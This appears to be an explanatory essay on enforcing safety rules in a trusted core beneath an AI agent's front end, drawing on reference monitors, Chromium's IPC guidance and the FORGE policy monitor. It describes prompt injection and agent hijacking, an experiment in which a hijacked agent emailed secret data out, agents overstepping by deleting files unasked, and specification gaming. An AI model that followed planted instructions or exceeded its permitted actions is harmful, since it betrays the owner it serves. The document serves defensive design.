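# Enforcing safety rules in a trusted core beneath the front end

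## Front ends, cores and reference monitors

Much of the software that acts for people has two parts. The front end, such as a web page, window or command line, displays information and takes input. The core carries out actions, such as deleting a file or sending money. In one long-standing design, the front end has no authority of its own. The core checks each request against a set of written rules, called the policy, before acting on it, so the rules hold even if an attacker controls the front end. This design grew out of work on shared military computers in the early 1970s. It applies equally to AI agents. An agent consists of a language model, the software that turns the model's output into actions, and any code the model causes to run.

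### A desktop assistant with two rules

Consider an AI assistant on its owner's laptop. Its window is a web page that shows the conversation and has a box for typing. Its core is a separate program that can delete files and make payments from the owner's account. The agent has no more authority than the window and can only send tool calls to the core. A tool call is a structured request to run a named function with given arguments. The core applies two rules.

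- R1: delete no file outside the project folder.
- R2: a payment above 500 dollars needs the owner's approval.

Suppose the owner types a request to delete some old drafts and pay a printer's invoice for 620 dollars. The window passes the text to the agent, and the model produces a tool call for each draft and another for the payment. The core works out where each draft is stored and deletes it if it is inside the project folder. The payment exceeds 500 dollars, so the core holds it until the owner approves. If one of the tool calls names a file among the family photographs, the core refuses. It still refuses if the agent repeats the request or attaches a justification, because R1 has no exception for good reasons.

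Ordinary desktop software already has this layout. Tauri is a framework for building desktop applications out of web pages. Its *Process Model* describes a core process, which alone has full access to the operating system, and separate browser-like processes that draw the windows. Messages between processes pass through the core, where a developer can intercept and filter them. Electron, an older framework of the same kind, has a "main" process and one "renderer" process for each window. Its *Process Model* traces the split to web browsers, which once ran everything in a single process, so one website that crashed or hung could affect the whole browser. Google's Chrome team gave each tab its own process, which also limited the harm that malicious code on a page could do to the rest of the browser.

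### Processes, privileges and the trust boundary

A process is a running program with its own memory, which the operating system keeps separate from that of other programs. Saltzer and Schroeder, in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975), explained the hardware behind this with a simple model. A special register in the processor holds two numbers: the base, which is the lowest memory address the program may use, and the bound, which is how many locations it may use from there. Extra hardware checks every memory reference against these numbers. A program with a base of 40,000 and a bound of 10,000 can reach only addresses 40,000 to 49,999.

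The scheme would be worthless if any program could load new numbers into the register, so the processor keeps another bit, the privileged state bit, and lets the register change only while that bit is on. An ordinary program can turn the bit on only with an instruction that, in the same step, transfers control to a planned entry point in the supervisor, the operating system's central program. The ordinary program's own code therefore never runs with the bit on. Modern processors use more elaborate tables, but they protect the assistant in the same way. Code in the window cannot write to the core's memory, so it cannot change the 500 in R2 to 50,000.

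Two processes with separate memory can still have the same privileges. Privileges are what the operating system or a service lets a given account or process do, and two processes that run under the same account can usually open and delete the same files. A window process with the owner's full file access could delete the photographs itself without sending the core a request. Tauri's documentation compares limiting a process's privileges to giving a gardener the key to the garden but not the key to the house. Electron's renderer processes once had, by default, a full set of programming functions for reaching the operating system, and the developers later disabled that default for security reasons. Under the old default, R1 would have bound only the requests that the window sent through the core. How far to separate the window and the core (separate processes, separate accounts, separate machines)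 is a design choice with different drawbacks at each step.

A trust boundary is the line that data crosses when it passes between components trusted to different degrees. Tauri's *Security* places it between the core's code, which has unconstrained access to system resources, and the code in the window, which can reach only what the message layer exposes. In the assistant, every tool call crosses this boundary. A tool call for the 620 dollars may include a note that the owner has already agreed, but the core cannot treat the note as approval because it comes from the less trusted side.

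### What "compromised" covers

A front end or an agent counts as compromised when whoever or whatever controls it does not follow the program's intended behaviour. This can happen in several different ways.

One risk is malicious code. The assistant's window is a web page, and developers build web pages largely from dependencies, which are libraries other people wrote. A malicious library in the page can do whatever the page can do, including sending tool calls to the core.

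Another is prompt injection, in which text that a model reads steers its behaviour. The model receives the owner's request and the printer's invoice as one stream of text, so it may act on a sentence in the invoice that is addressed to it. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) calls this agent hijacking when an attacker plants such instructions in data that an agent is likely to take in. Developers have tried to detect the planted text, to train models to rank real instructions above it, and to mark which passages are data. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection*, from the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), objects that all of these methods try to impose a distinction between instructions and data on a technology that does not inherently make one. It recommends thinking of the model as an "inherently confusable deputy". A confused deputy is a component that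 is led to use its own legitimate authority for someone who lacks it.

The NCSC thinks it very possible that prompt injection will never be completely fixed, according to ITPro's *NCSC issues urgent warning over growing AI prompt injection risks*. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK NCSC Raises Alarms Over Prompt Injection Attacks* quotes the agency's advice to reduce the risk and the impact instead of hoping for a fix. R1 and R2 reduce the impact by limiting what a misled model can cause, but they don't make the model harder to mislead.

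A model can also overstep without an attacker. If asked to free disk space, it may try to delete the photographs because they are the largest files. A request for information that NIST published in the Federal Register (2026) on 8 January lists this among the risks of agents. It mentions specification gaming, which means satisfying the letter of an instruction in a way its author did not want, and the pursuit of misaligned objectives. The request describes such models as "uncompromised" because nobody has tampered with them. The broader definition above includes them because it depends on how the agent behaves, not on who is to blame.

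Finally, the front end may have ordinary bugs. For example, its window might display one file's name but send the core another file's path. NIST separates ordinary software flaws, such as those in authentication or memory management, from risks specific to agents, but an ordinary flaw can cause the same forbidden deletion.

The design has little choice but to treat all these cases alike, because the core receives only the request. A request to delete a particular file can be identical whether it came from a hostile library, a planted sentence, a model doing more than it was asked or a programming mistake. A check built to withstand deliberate attack will also stop a bug that makes the same request. Saltzer and Schroeder did not count features that only prevent mistakes as protection, because such features may not stop an attack. The cause still matters to whoever has to repair the program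 afterwards.

### The reference monitor

The core in this example is a small instance of an idea from a study for the US Air Force, which wanted computers that people with different security clearances could use at the same time. The Air Force commissioned a panel of specialists to plan the necessary research, and *Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (Anderson, 1972) set out the panel's findings. The central threat was the malicious user, a person with legitimate access to the machine who writes programs to seize control of it. Commercial systems of the time offered little defence because their designers had assumed a benign environment and built controls to contain accidents. A compromised agent is in roughly the same position as the malicious user. It already has access, it can often run code, and most of its requests are proper ones.

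The panel's answer was the reference monitor, which checks every attempt by a program to use another program, data or a device against a list of what that user or program may do. Anderson drew the list as a table, with users and programs down the side, the things they might use along the top, and the permitted operations in the cells. R1 is easy to express in such a table by entering "delete" in the agent's row only under the project folder. R2 is harder to express this way because the permission depends on an amount and on another party's consent. Saltzer and Schroeder considered a similar case, a file that may change only if two users agree. For such cases they described the protected subsystem, a set of programs that alone can access the protected data and that other programs can enter only at specified points. The assistant's core is a protected subsystem for payments.

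Anderson attached three requirements to the mechanism that implements a reference monitor:

1. It must be tamper proof.
2. It must always be invoked.
3. It must be small enough for analysis and tests whose completeness someone can assure.

Resistance to tampering is easy to overlook in practice. If the assistant stores its policy in a file inside the project folder, where the agent may write freely, the agent could rewrite R1 even if the check for it is flawless.

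Constant invocation, also known as complete mediation, means that every protected action passes the check. Anderson concluded that if a system suspends the check for some programs, those programs become part of the security apparatus and must themselves be tamper proof and small. If an assistant has a "tidy up" feature that deletes files without consulting R1, somebody must therefore verify that feature's code as well.

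The size limit follows from the other two requirements, because someone has to establish that the mechanism always works correctly and cannot be bypassed. Anderson (1972), in *Computer Security Technology Planning Study. Volume 2*, explained why the operating systems of the time could not meet this limit. They had more than 100,000 instructions, most of which ran with total privilege, so a flaw almost anywhere could give an attacker control of the machine, and there was no practical way to validate every path through the code.

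Anderson used a commercial system, the HIS 635 computer running the GCOS III operating system, as an example of failure on all three counts. Its hardware confined each user's program to its own area of memory. But a program had to call the operating system to read or write a file, and most of the operating system ran with that confinement suspended, so the check was not always invoked. Even if the operating system itself was counted as the checking mechanism, its 200,000 to 300,000 instructions were far too many to analyse completely. The system was also open to tampering, as a number of successful penetration exercises had already shown.

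Anderson listed the conditions the concept depends on: the system has correctly identified its users, the hardware works, and other measures protect the equipment and the lines of communication. R1 needs little from that list beyond working hardware and a laptop that nobody has opened up. R2 needs more, because the core has to establish that an approval came from the owner.

### The trusted computing base

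The trusted computing base consists of all the components whose failure could break the rules. "Trusted" means only that the rules depend on these components, whether or not they are trustworthy. For the assistant, it includes the core, the operating system that isolates the core's memory, the processor, and the tools that produced the core. Anderson warned that someone could plant trap doors, or hidden ways past the controls, in supplied software. He wanted compilers (the programs that translate source code into machine instructions) to be certified free of trap doors or to have their output independently checked.

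The web page, its libraries and the model should all lie outside the trusted computing base. R1 will then hold even if any of them fails completely, though such a failure could still do great damage without breaking R1, such as deleting every file in the project folder. What belongs in the trusted computing base also depends on the rule. For R2, it includes the code that makes payments and whatever carries the owner's approval to the core. If the approval button is part of the web page, and the core accepts the click as proof, the web page is in the trusted computing base for R2, though not for R1.

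### Four design principles

Saltzer and Schroeder wrote that nobody at the time knew how to build a large system without security flaws. Lacking a method, they offered eight principles, drawn from experience, that tend to reduce the number and severity of flaws. Four of them apply directly to the core.

Their version of complete mediation covers start-up, recovery, shutdown and maintenance as well as normal operation. They also advise suspicion of any shortcut that reuses the result of an earlier check. For R1, this means the core checks the location of every file immediately before deleting it, even when the core's own clean-up routine requests the deletion.

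Least privilege means giving each program and user only the privileges the job requires. This limits the damage from an error and leaves fewer programs to audit after a misuse. For R1, the window's process should have no permission to delete files, and the core should have it only where its work requires it.

Economy of mechanism means keeping the design as simple and small as possible. This matters particularly for security because normal users do not try improper paths, so an error that opens one goes unnoticed until someone inspects the code line by line. R1 should therefore be enforced in one short function that every deletion calls, rather than in separate checks across the features that delete things.

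Fail-safe defaults allow only what is explicitly permitted. Saltzer and Schroeder credited the idea to E. Glaser, who suggested it in 1965 and later chaired the Air Force panel. A mistake in a list of permissions tends to block something legitimate, and somebody soon complains, whereas one in a list of prohibitions tends to let something through that nobody may notice. R1 should therefore name the one folder where deletion is allowed and refuse everything else, including any file whose location the core cannot determine. Refusing when the check cannot be completed is called failing closed.

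Saltzer and Schroeder regarded the principles as warnings, not absolute rules, so a violation is a reason to review that part of a design carefully. One such reason in Tauri is that code in the core, and in any plugin a developer adds to it, has full access to the system's resources, which is hard to reconcile with least privilege. In an assistant built that way, with no further restriction from the operating system, a faulty plugin could delete the photographs without calling the function that checks R1.

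## The argument for putting hard restrictions below the front end

A developer could put the check for R1, the rule against deleting files outside the project folder, in the assistant's window, in the model's instructions or in the core. The case for the core rests on four premises:

1. Every action passes through the core, while front ends multiply.
2. The front end handles the most untrusted content and changes most often.
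3. A restriction that exists only in a front end binds only those who use that front end.
4. People can examine a small core more thoroughly than a large interface.

### Four front ends and one core

Suppose the assistant's developers add a command line, a text-editor plug-in and a client for the owner's phone alongside the window. Four programs can now request a deletion, so if R1 is enforced in the front ends, the developers have to write it four times. If they leave it out of the phone client, a request from the phone can delete the family photographs even if the other three programs check R1 correctly, because the request never passes through those checks.

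Each new front end makes such a gap more likely. If each team has a 5 per cent chance of getting the check wrong, and their mistakes are independent, the chance that all four get it right is 0.95⁴, or about 81 per cent. With ten front ends, it is about 60 per cent. The core's check can also be wrong, but that risk does not grow with the number of front ends, and one repair fixes it for all of them. If R1 is in the core, the core rejects the phone's request even though the phone client does not include the rule.

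Coven, a program that launches coding agents on a developer's own machine, has this layout. Coven's *Safety Model* treats the command line, a workspace program, a plug-in, scripts and future desktop clients as untrusted. A background program must recheck every sensitive request and reject any working directory outside the project folder, which is close to R1. The document sets out boundaries that the code should keep, but it is not an audit, and it lists several protections as work still to do.

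The premise depends on complete mediation, which developers have to build. *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (Palumbo, Choudhary et al., 2026) presents FORGE, a monitor that checks an agent's actions against a written policy. Its guarantee that a forbidden action never runs is conditional on complete mediation. *Securing AI agents*, a sasylabs post about the same project, adds a reason to keep the check in one function: if programmers write it by hand at each place that performs an action, one added later can silently bypass the rule.

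### Untrusted content and frequent change

The window displays web content, and the agent reads invoices, emails and whatever else the owner gives it, much of it written by strangers. The core is much less exposed because it receives a function name and a few arguments, but an argument such as a file path may still be hostile text. If developers move the code that reads invoices into the core, the core takes on the same risk as the front end.

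Code that changes often is more likely to lose a check, since any revision might drop it. Interfaces tend to change often, while R1 could stay the same for years. But in some projects the core changes as often as the interface, for example by gaining a new tool every week, and each tool may bring a new way to delete files. R1's check therefore belongs in a part of the core that rarely changes.

### Client-side enforcement

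Web developers know the third premise from long experience. The Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE), a public catalogue of types of software flaw maintained by the American non-profit MITRE, includes *CWE-602*, "client-side enforcement of server-side security", in which a server relies on the client to perform a check that protects the server. The client corresponds to the front end and the server to the core.

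The entry gives the example of a server that accepts two commands, one to check a user's name and password and one to change the address on the user's account. The client sends the second command only after the first has succeeded, so the server's programmer assumed that anyone who asks to change an address has already logged in. Someone who removes the login step from the client can change another person's address. An attacker can also leave a client-side check in place and alter the values after it has run.

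MITRE recommends repeating on the server every security check that the client makes. For products with many communication channels, it also recommends managing trust centrally, so that a programmer is less likely to omit a check from a single code path, as happened in the phone client.

The flaw is still common. MITRE cites OT:ICEFALL, a 2022 study that reported 56 vulnerabilities in industrial control products from ten vendors, several of which relied on the client for authentication. The vulnerability database page *Client-Side Enforcement of Server-Side Security*, from GCVE, lists 285 vulnerabilities under the entry, including one from June 2026. That total is only a rough guide because it depends on how people classify their reports.

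### Rules in a system prompt

A system prompt is text that a developer places before the conversation to steer a model. If a rule such as "Never delete files outside the project folder" appears only there, the core will carry out any deletion command it receives from the model. Client-side enforcement has the same flaw.

A rule in a system prompt is weaker than a client-side check. The check is ordinary code that gives the same result every time in an unmodified client, so someone has to alter or replace the client to get past it. Prompt injection can override a rule in a system prompt without changing any code. sasylabs illustrates this with a customer-service agent that must not refund more than 100 dollars without a manager's approval. The customer's own message influences the model's decision about whether the policy applies. The rule can also fail without an attacker, because instructions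 lose influence as a conversation grows, and a service may switch to a weaker model.

OWASP, a non-profit that publishes lists of common security risks, reaches the same conclusion. Its *LLM07:2025 System Prompt Leakage* (2025) advises against using the system prompt as a security control. In one example, which resembles R2, a bank's chatbot has a limit of 5,000 dollars a day written in its prompt. Someone who discovers the limit may try to get around it, but OWASP considers the leak a lesser problem than the decision to leave authorisation to the model. It recommends doing such checks outside the model, where they are deterministic, meaning that the same request in the same circumstances always gets the same answer.

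Palumbo and colleagues compared rules written in prompts with outside enforcement by FORGE, which checks an agent's actions. In one experiment, an agent running on GPT-4.1-mini had to summarise a document and email the summary, but the document contained planted instructions to send secret data to an outside address. With only a prompt forbidding this, the agent sent the data in all five trials. With FORGE, it never sent the data and still completed a harmless version of the task every time. Five trials with one small model are weak evidence of how often a stronger model would fail. In a second experiment, on a multi-agent system for monitoring drug safety, agents made 40 unauthorised accesses to US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) resources over 15 trials under prompt-based rules, and none with FORGE.

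On AgentDojo, a set of test tasks for prompt injection, FORGE reduced successful attacks from 14.1 to 0.9 per cent, but in runs without an attack the share of tasks completed fell from 83.7 to 62.5 per cent. On a customer-service benchmark with detailed business rules, however, FORGE raised success on airline tasks from 74.7 to 81.5 per cent, perhaps because each refusal came with feedback that the agent could use. The effect of enforcement on task completion seems to depend heavily on how well the policy fits the work. The customer-service agents also had the rules in their prompts throughout, which is sensible because it should reduce the number of requests that the core has to refuse.

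### What a small core makes possible

Anderson wanted a reference monitor small enough to analyze completely. sasylabs describes this analysis as checking whether every action with outside effects reaches the monitor and whether the monitor's decisions match the policy. For R1, a reviewer would find each place in the core that deletes files, confirm that it calls the check, and then examine the check. For the front end, a reviewer would have to determine whether any combination of text, clicks and library code could lead to a forbidden deletion, and nobody can do that for a language model.

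The core must actually be small, though. FORGE's trusted computing base includes the monitor and the components that intercept actions and record which events influenced which. An assistant whose core also contains a dozen plug-ins with full file access loses most of the advantage.

Examining the core also shows only that it applies the rule as written. If the owner mistakenly sets the project folder to the entire home directory, a flawless core will still let the agent delete the photographs. Palumbo and colleagues exclude this kind of error from their guarantee, as well as any policy that lets the agent change the policy itself.

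### The Therac-25 accidents

The Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine made by Atomic Energy of Canada Limited (AECL), gave massive overdoses in six known accidents between June 1985 and January 1987, causing deaths and serious injuries. *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents* (Leveson and Turner, 1993) describes how software had taken over work that hardware used to do. The earlier Therac-20 had independent circuits that monitored the electron beam, and mechanical interlocks, devices that physically prevent operation in an unsafe state. AECL decided not to duplicate all of these in the Therac-25 and relied more on its software.

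Two of the accidents happened at a clinic in Tyler, Texas. An operator entered the wrong treatment mode and corrected it within about eight seconds, while the software was still setting the machine's magnets. The screen showed the correction, but the routine that set the beam's parameters did not detect it. A separate routine positioned the turntable according to the new entry. The beam and the turntable could then be set for different treatments, and the software apparently did not check for a mismatch.

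The Therac-20's software contained the same error, but no one was injured because the hardware interlocks limited its consequences. No one recognised the error until after the Therac-25 accidents. This is good evidence that an independent check underneath a complicated program can limit the harm from faults that nobody knows about. The FDA concluded in 1987 that software alone could not assure safe operation. Leveson and Turner describe one of the resulting changes, a hardware circuit that stops the beam after a single pulse at an unsafe level.

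The Therac-25 case does not show that moving a rule from a front end into a software core makes it safe. The machine had no such division, since the routine that read the keyboard shared memory with the routines that set up the beam. Much of the failure was in the part that carried out actions, which in the assistant would be the core. Leveson and Turner concluded that software should never have sole responsibility for safety, and that applies to a software core too. Keeping a core small makes it easier to examine but does not ensure that anyone examines it. The Therac-25 program was small by modern standards, written by one person for a computer with 32K of memory, but it had very little documentation and apparently little testing of the software on its own.

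The case also involved no attacker, so it offers no evidence about resistance to deliberate attack. The two machines differed in other ways, and Leveson and Turner warn against blaming the accidents on one cause. They call the user interface "really a side issue" and give weight to poor engineering practice and the maker's habit of fixing one fault at a time. In *The Therac-25*, Leveson (2017) reported that thirty years later, engineers in many industries were still replacing hardware interlocks with software.

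### The end-to-end argument

*End-to-End Arguments in System Design* (Saltzer, Reed and Clark, 1984), a famous paper on computer networks, seems to recommend the opposite of a strong core. It argues that many functions belong in the applications at the ends of a system, because only the applications have the information needed to perform them completely. Its main example is copying a file from one computer to another. The network can check every packet, but a disk or the copying program can also damage the file. The application can catch all of these errors by reading the finished copy back from the disk and comparing its checksum, a short number computed from the contents, with that of the original. Once it does so, a more reliable network saves time but does not make the result more correct.

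Saltzer and colleagues also described what happens when people trust the lower layer too much. A network at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology checked packets on each link between gateways, so programmers assumed their data was safe. The checks did not cover copying inside a gateway, and one faulty gateway swapped a pair of bytes about once in every million bytes it copied. This corrupted source files of an operating system, and their owners had to correct them by comparing them with old printouts.

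The assistant's core similarly cannot tell whether the owner still needs a draft or whether the printer's invoice is genuine. R1 allows the agent to delete the only copy of an important chapter if it is in the project folder, and R2 allows a payment of 499 dollars to a fraudster. Someone at a higher level still has to make these judgements, and a developer who trusts the core may neglect them. Crude rules also hinder legitimate work. In Help Net Security's *Stop watching what AI agents say and start watching what they do*, Ariel Assaraf, whose company Coralogix sells monitoring software, said that requiring human approval for every action touching live systems made agents nearly useless during incidents.

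The reply is that the end-to-end argument is about helping applications that cooperate with the function, while R1 is for an application that may be working against it. Saltzer and colleagues recognised this difference. They accepted that a network might encrypt all traffic automatically to stop a "misbehaving user or application program" from deliberately leaking information. They regarded this as a separate requirement from the application's own encryption, and thought neither mechanism could fully meet both. According to Rickard's *The End-to-End Principle in System Design*, Clark recognised in a 2000 follow-up that many people on the internet might not have others' interests at heart.

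In the file-copying example, the decisive check happens at the copy's final destination. A deletion takes effect in the core, which is better placed than the window to identify the file being deleted. The objection does hold for a rule such as "delete only drafts that nobody needs", because no monitor can tell from the request whether anyone needs a draft. The agent and the owner have to make that judgement, and the core should enforce a few rules whose facts it can check itself.

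### The core as a single point of failure

If R1 exists in only one place, one mistake there removes it for all four front ends. A core that crashes, or that wrongly refuses everything, stops the whole assistant. An attacker who takes over the core gains every power it has. Leveson and Turner's principle that no single software error should be able to cause a catastrophe counts against this design as much as it did against the Therac-25.

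Spreading R1 across the four front ends does not solve the problem, however, because each request passes through only one of them and so gets only one check. Redundancy helps only when the same request has to pass several checks in turn. For example, the operating system could also deny the core's account permission to delete anything outside the project folder. If the core's check and this permission each had a 5 per cent chance of being defective, and the defects were independent, the chance that both were defective would be 0.25 per cent. The defects would not be independent if both took the project folder's location from the same setting, because an error in that setting would make both fail.

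The risk to availability is partly unavoidable, because the core carries out the deletions and a crash would stop them wherever R1 was checked. The check also adds delays and can wrongly refuse requests. Palumbo and colleagues measured a median of less than a millisecond per decision on the customer-service tasks, but total running time in the email experiment rose by 35 to 104 per cent, depending on the policy. Part of the increase came from extra exchanges with the model after refusals.

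### Copies of the rule that drift apart

A usable window will probably contain a copy of R1 even when the core enforces it. For example, it might grey out the delete button for files outside the project folder, so that the owner doesn't have to click and wait for a refusal. Over time, the two copies can diverge. If the owner adds a second permitted folder and only the core's policy changes, the window will block legitimate deletions. If the owner narrows the permitted area and again only the core's policy changes, the window will offer deletions that the core refuses. Neither error breaks R1, but both make the assistant frustrating to use. The duplication becomes dangerous if a programmer sees the window's check, assumes it is sufficient and removes the one in the core.

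MITRE still recommends keeping client-side checks because they give users feedback and slightly reduce the server's work. To limit drift, the window can query the core for what it currently allows instead of storing its own version of the rule. Coven requires this for future desktop-control features, whose clients must find out which actions are available before displaying them. Coven also lists compatibility tests between the core and outside clients among its priorities.

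Keeping the front end's copy of the rules in step with the core's also helps the core detect attacks. MITRE points out that a request the front end should have rejected may be a sign of attack. The core can use that signal only if the front end's copy is current, because an outdated front end will send forbidden requests on behalf of an honest owner.

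## How a core checks requests from a front end it does not trust

A rule like R1 is only as reliable as the code that applies it to each message. Suppose the agent asks the assistant's core to delete an old chapter in the project's drafts folder. The core must receive the message, identify the sender, parse the contents, work out which file the path refers to, look up the rule, delete that file, record the deletion and reply. A mistake at almost any of these steps can let through a deletion that R1 forbids.

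Much of the public guidance on these steps comes from Chromium, the open-source project behind Google Chrome. Chrome's browser process, which has full access to the computer, corresponds to the core, and its renderers, the processes that draw web pages, correspond to the front end. Chromium's *IPC Reviews*, a guide for programmers who change the messages between these processes, compares the browser process to an operating system's kernel. The messages are then like system calls, the requests that programs make to a kernel.

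### Receiving and reading the message

The core first needs a copy of the message that nobody else can change. Programs often pass large messages through shared memory, a region both processes can use, because this is fast. The sender may therefore be able to change a message while the receiver is reading it. Chromium's *Mojo “Style” Guide*, which covers Chrome's message system, tells programmers to copy such data before parsing it if the sender is untrustworthy. Without the copy, the assistant's core could check the path of a draft and then read the path of a photograph from the same location.

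The core must also identify which program sent the message. It can do this from the connection, which it set up when it started the agent. A sender's name inside the message is unnecessary and may be false. Suppose the core lets a settings program choose the project folder but lets the agent only delete files. If the core relied on a "sender" field, the agent could pose as the settings program, set the project folder to the home directory, and delete the family photographs without breaking R1. Mozilla's *Document security 'policy' on privileged chrome api access in the child*, a discussion of similar rules for Firefox, advises never letting a page identify itself. Chrome's browser process already keeps track of which site each renderer is showing, and Chromium's guide says that a function that asks the renderer for this information "has a conceptual error, and quite possibly, a vulnerability".

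Next, the core parses the message, turning its bytes into a function name and arguments. A strict parser accepts only the fields, types and lengths that the function needs, and rejects anything else instead of trying to interpret it. A lenient parser might accept a message with two path fields. If the code for R1 then read the first path and the code for deletion read the second, the core would check one file and delete another.

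A good message format makes some malformed input impossible. *IPC Reviews* gives the example of a function that receives a point in space as a list. The function must check that the list has exactly three numbers, and a programmer may forget to write the check. If the format instead defines a point as three fields, x, y and z, a sender cannot supply two numbers or four.

The parser is a target because it handles hostile bytes before any rule applies to them. Chromium's *The browser process should not handle messages from web content* warns against using C++ to process websites' messages in the browser process, where a small memory error can give an attacker control of the program. Such code would probably violate Chromium's "Rule of Two", which allows a piece of code to have at most two of these three: untrusted input, an unsafe language and high privileges. The assistant's core cannot avoid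 untrusted input or high privileges, so its developers should write it in a memory-safe language.

### Finding the file and applying the rule

The same file can have many paths. Two dots in a path mean "go up one folder", so a path can begin in the project folder and end among the photographs. A folder inside the project can also be a link to a folder somewhere else. If the core compared only the text of a path with R1, it would approve both kinds of path. It might also approve a neighbouring folder called "project-old", because that name begins with "project". The core therefore has to follow every link and upward step to find the file's actual location, and then compare that location with the project folder's, one folder name at a time.

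For downloads, Chromium avoids most of this problem by not letting the renderer choose a location. In the guide's example, a renderer asks to save a file as `.bashrc` in the user's home folder, where a command-line shell may run its contents the next time it starts. The guide recommends that the browser process accept only a bare file name and kill any renderer that sends more, since an uncompromised one never would. The browser process should then remove anything risky from the name, such as leading dots, and add the path of its own downloads folder before it. The assistant could similarly accept only paths relative to the project folder, but it would still have to resolve links, because drafts can be in subfolders.

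The core can now look up the rule, using only its own copy of the policy. If it took the project folder's location from the request, the agent could choose the boundary that R1 is supposed to set. Chromium applies the same reasoning to powerful features that are not yet on by default. The process that can carry out a feature should check whether it is on, because a compromised renderer could otherwise turn the feature on for itself. If the core cannot read its policy, it refuses the request.

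### The gap between check and use

Suppose the core has resolved the path, found a draft and approved the deletion. It then passes the path to the operating system, which resolves it again. The agent can write freely in the project folder, so between the two checks it could replace the drafts folder with a link to the photographs, and the core would delete a photograph instead of the draft it approved. Programmers call this a time-of-check to time-of-use bug. Making the core faster does not fix it, because an attacker can keep trying until the timing works.

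The core can prevent this by acting on the same object it checked. On Linux and similar systems, a program that opens a folder gets a handle that still refers to that folder even if someone renames it or puts a link in its place. The core can open the drafts folder, check that folder's location, and delete a named entry inside it through the handle. The agent could still swap one entry for another just before the deletion, but the core would then delete something else in the folder it had checked, not a photograph.

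Rules about network addresses have the same gap, and it can be harder to close. Grida, a design editor whose desktop version includes an AI agent, lets users connect the agent to a model provider of their choice. The program looks up the provider's host name to get a numerical address, but the lookup might return one address during the check and another when the connection opens. Grida's *Agent security* explains that the program cannot yet bind the lookup and the choice of network route to the connection in a single step. For custom providers, the program therefore accepts only numerical addresses and names that refer to the user's own machine. This is less convenient for some users, but it avoids relying on a check that may be out of date.

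Permission can also change while a request is in progress. Grida checks each completed upload again against the current list of permitted destinations before sending it on. Likewise, an assistant that queued deletions would have to apply R1 just before each deletion, in case the owner had narrowed the project folder since it was queued.

### What the core has to remember

Some checks depend on earlier events, so the core needs its own record of them. *The Security Architecture of the Chromium Browser* (Barth, Jackson and Reis) describes how Chrome handled uploads when it launched in 2008. When a user attached a file to an email, the privileged part of the browser displayed the list of files, then recorded which one the user picked and which renderer could upload it. The permission ended when that renderer exited. If the browser had instead relied on a renderer to report which file the user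 picked, a compromised renderer could have uploaded any file on the disk.

In the assistant, R2 requires this kind of record. When the core holds the 620-dollar payment for approval, it must store the amount and payee itself. If it took those details from a later message saying the owner had agreed, the agent could change them after the owner saw them.

The core must also track which stage an exchange has reached, because a well-formed message can arrive at the wrong time, such as a request to finish a task that never started. Chromium's guide advises keeping this kind of shared state to a minimum. For example, one function that takes both a start and a destination is safer than two functions that set them separately, because callers cannot then call the next function with only one of them set. Keeping state also creates new errors, because a malicious page can send many messages and then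 close, leaving the browser process to handle the backlog using page data it has already discarded.

### Recording and replying

The core should record both deletions and refusals in a log the agent cannot write to. Otherwise the owner can't find out later what the agent did or notice that it has tried to delete the photographs forty times. It is safest to write the entry before deleting the file and add the result afterwards, so that a crash in between does not hide the deletion. It is harder to decide how much to record. Grida keeps the arguments of tool calls out of its logs to protect private data, but an R1 log without the file's path would do little to help an owner looking for a missing chapter.

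Refusing a request also takes care. Chrome's function for reporting a bad message does not stop the code that calls it, so the programmer must end the operation explicitly. The Chromium project calls continuing after the report "a surprisingly common bug." The core should not crash on bad input, or a compromised front end could shut it down at will. A refusal can also disclose information. *Causality Laundering* (Chinaei, 2026) points out that returning "permission denied" instead of "file not found" reveals that a file exists.

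### Chromium's assumption about renderers

Chromium's *Threat Model And Defenses Against Compromised Renderers* assumes that an attacker may be able to run any code inside a renderer. The attacker can then forge messages to the browser process or impersonate a browser extension. *IPC Reviews* gives the example of a function that returns the cookies for whatever web address the renderer supplies. Cookies are small pieces of data that a site stores in the browser, often including proof that the user has logged in. A renderer showing an email page normally requests only the email site's cookies, but a compromised one could request those of the user's bank.

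Chrome relies on three defences. The sandbox stops a renderer from reaching files and devices directly. Checks on messages stop it from getting the browser process to reach them on its behalf. Site Isolation puts pages from different websites into different renderers, so that a renderer does not hold another site's data in its own memory. Each defence would be much weaker alone. Without the sandbox, a compromised renderer could bypass the message checks by accessing files and devices directly, and without Site Isolation, it could read a bank's page loaded in the same renderer.

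The assistant needs the sandbox and the message checks for the same reasons. Site Isolation matters if the assistant works for several people or on several confidential projects, because a compromised agent can reveal anything already in its memory.

### Chrome's design in 2008

Chrome did not originally check which site's data a rendering engine asked for. In the design that Barth and colleagues described, a "browser kernel" handled files, the network and the screen, while sandboxed rendering engines handled web pages. Only the engines enforced the same-origin policy, which stops one website's scripts from reading another's data. Because the kernel did not distinguish between sites when an engine made a request, an attacker who took over one engine could obtain every site's cookies and all the passwords saved in the browser.

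This was a deliberate compromise. Web pages often include images and style sheets from other sites, and a kernel that had no information about a page's contents could not block requests across sites without breaking ordinary pages. Coarse rules also kept the kernel's checks simple. The kernel concentrated on protecting the user's files, sending all downloads to one folder and refusing certain file names that Windows treats specially. It also avoided decoding complicated data. To show a website's icon, it fetched the image, passed it to a rendering engine to decode, and copied the resulting plain bitmap to the screen, so a flaw in the image decoder would not expose the kernel.

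Before Chrome's first public test version, Barth and colleagues found a bug in how its rendering engine handled XML, a format for structured text. An XML document can name an outside address whose contents the browser should insert, and the rendering engine passed these requests to the kernel without checking them. The kernel's rules blocked requests for local files, so the user's files stayed private even though the developers had built the kernel without knowing about the bug. But the rules allowed requests for pages from other websites, so a malicious document could read those pages.

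The paper also classifies 129 vulnerabilities that the makers of Internet Explorer, Firefox and Safari had patched in one year by where each would have been in Chrome's design. Of the 54 that let an attacker run arbitrary code, 38 would have been in the sandboxed rendering engine and 11 in the kernel. Eight of those 11 arose because the code did not sufficiently check the inputs to system calls. More sandboxing would not have helped with those eight, because some privileged code eventually has to make the system call. The numbers are small and come from other browsers, but they suggest that poor checking of requests may be the main danger in a core once the riskiest code has moved out of it.

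### Site Isolation

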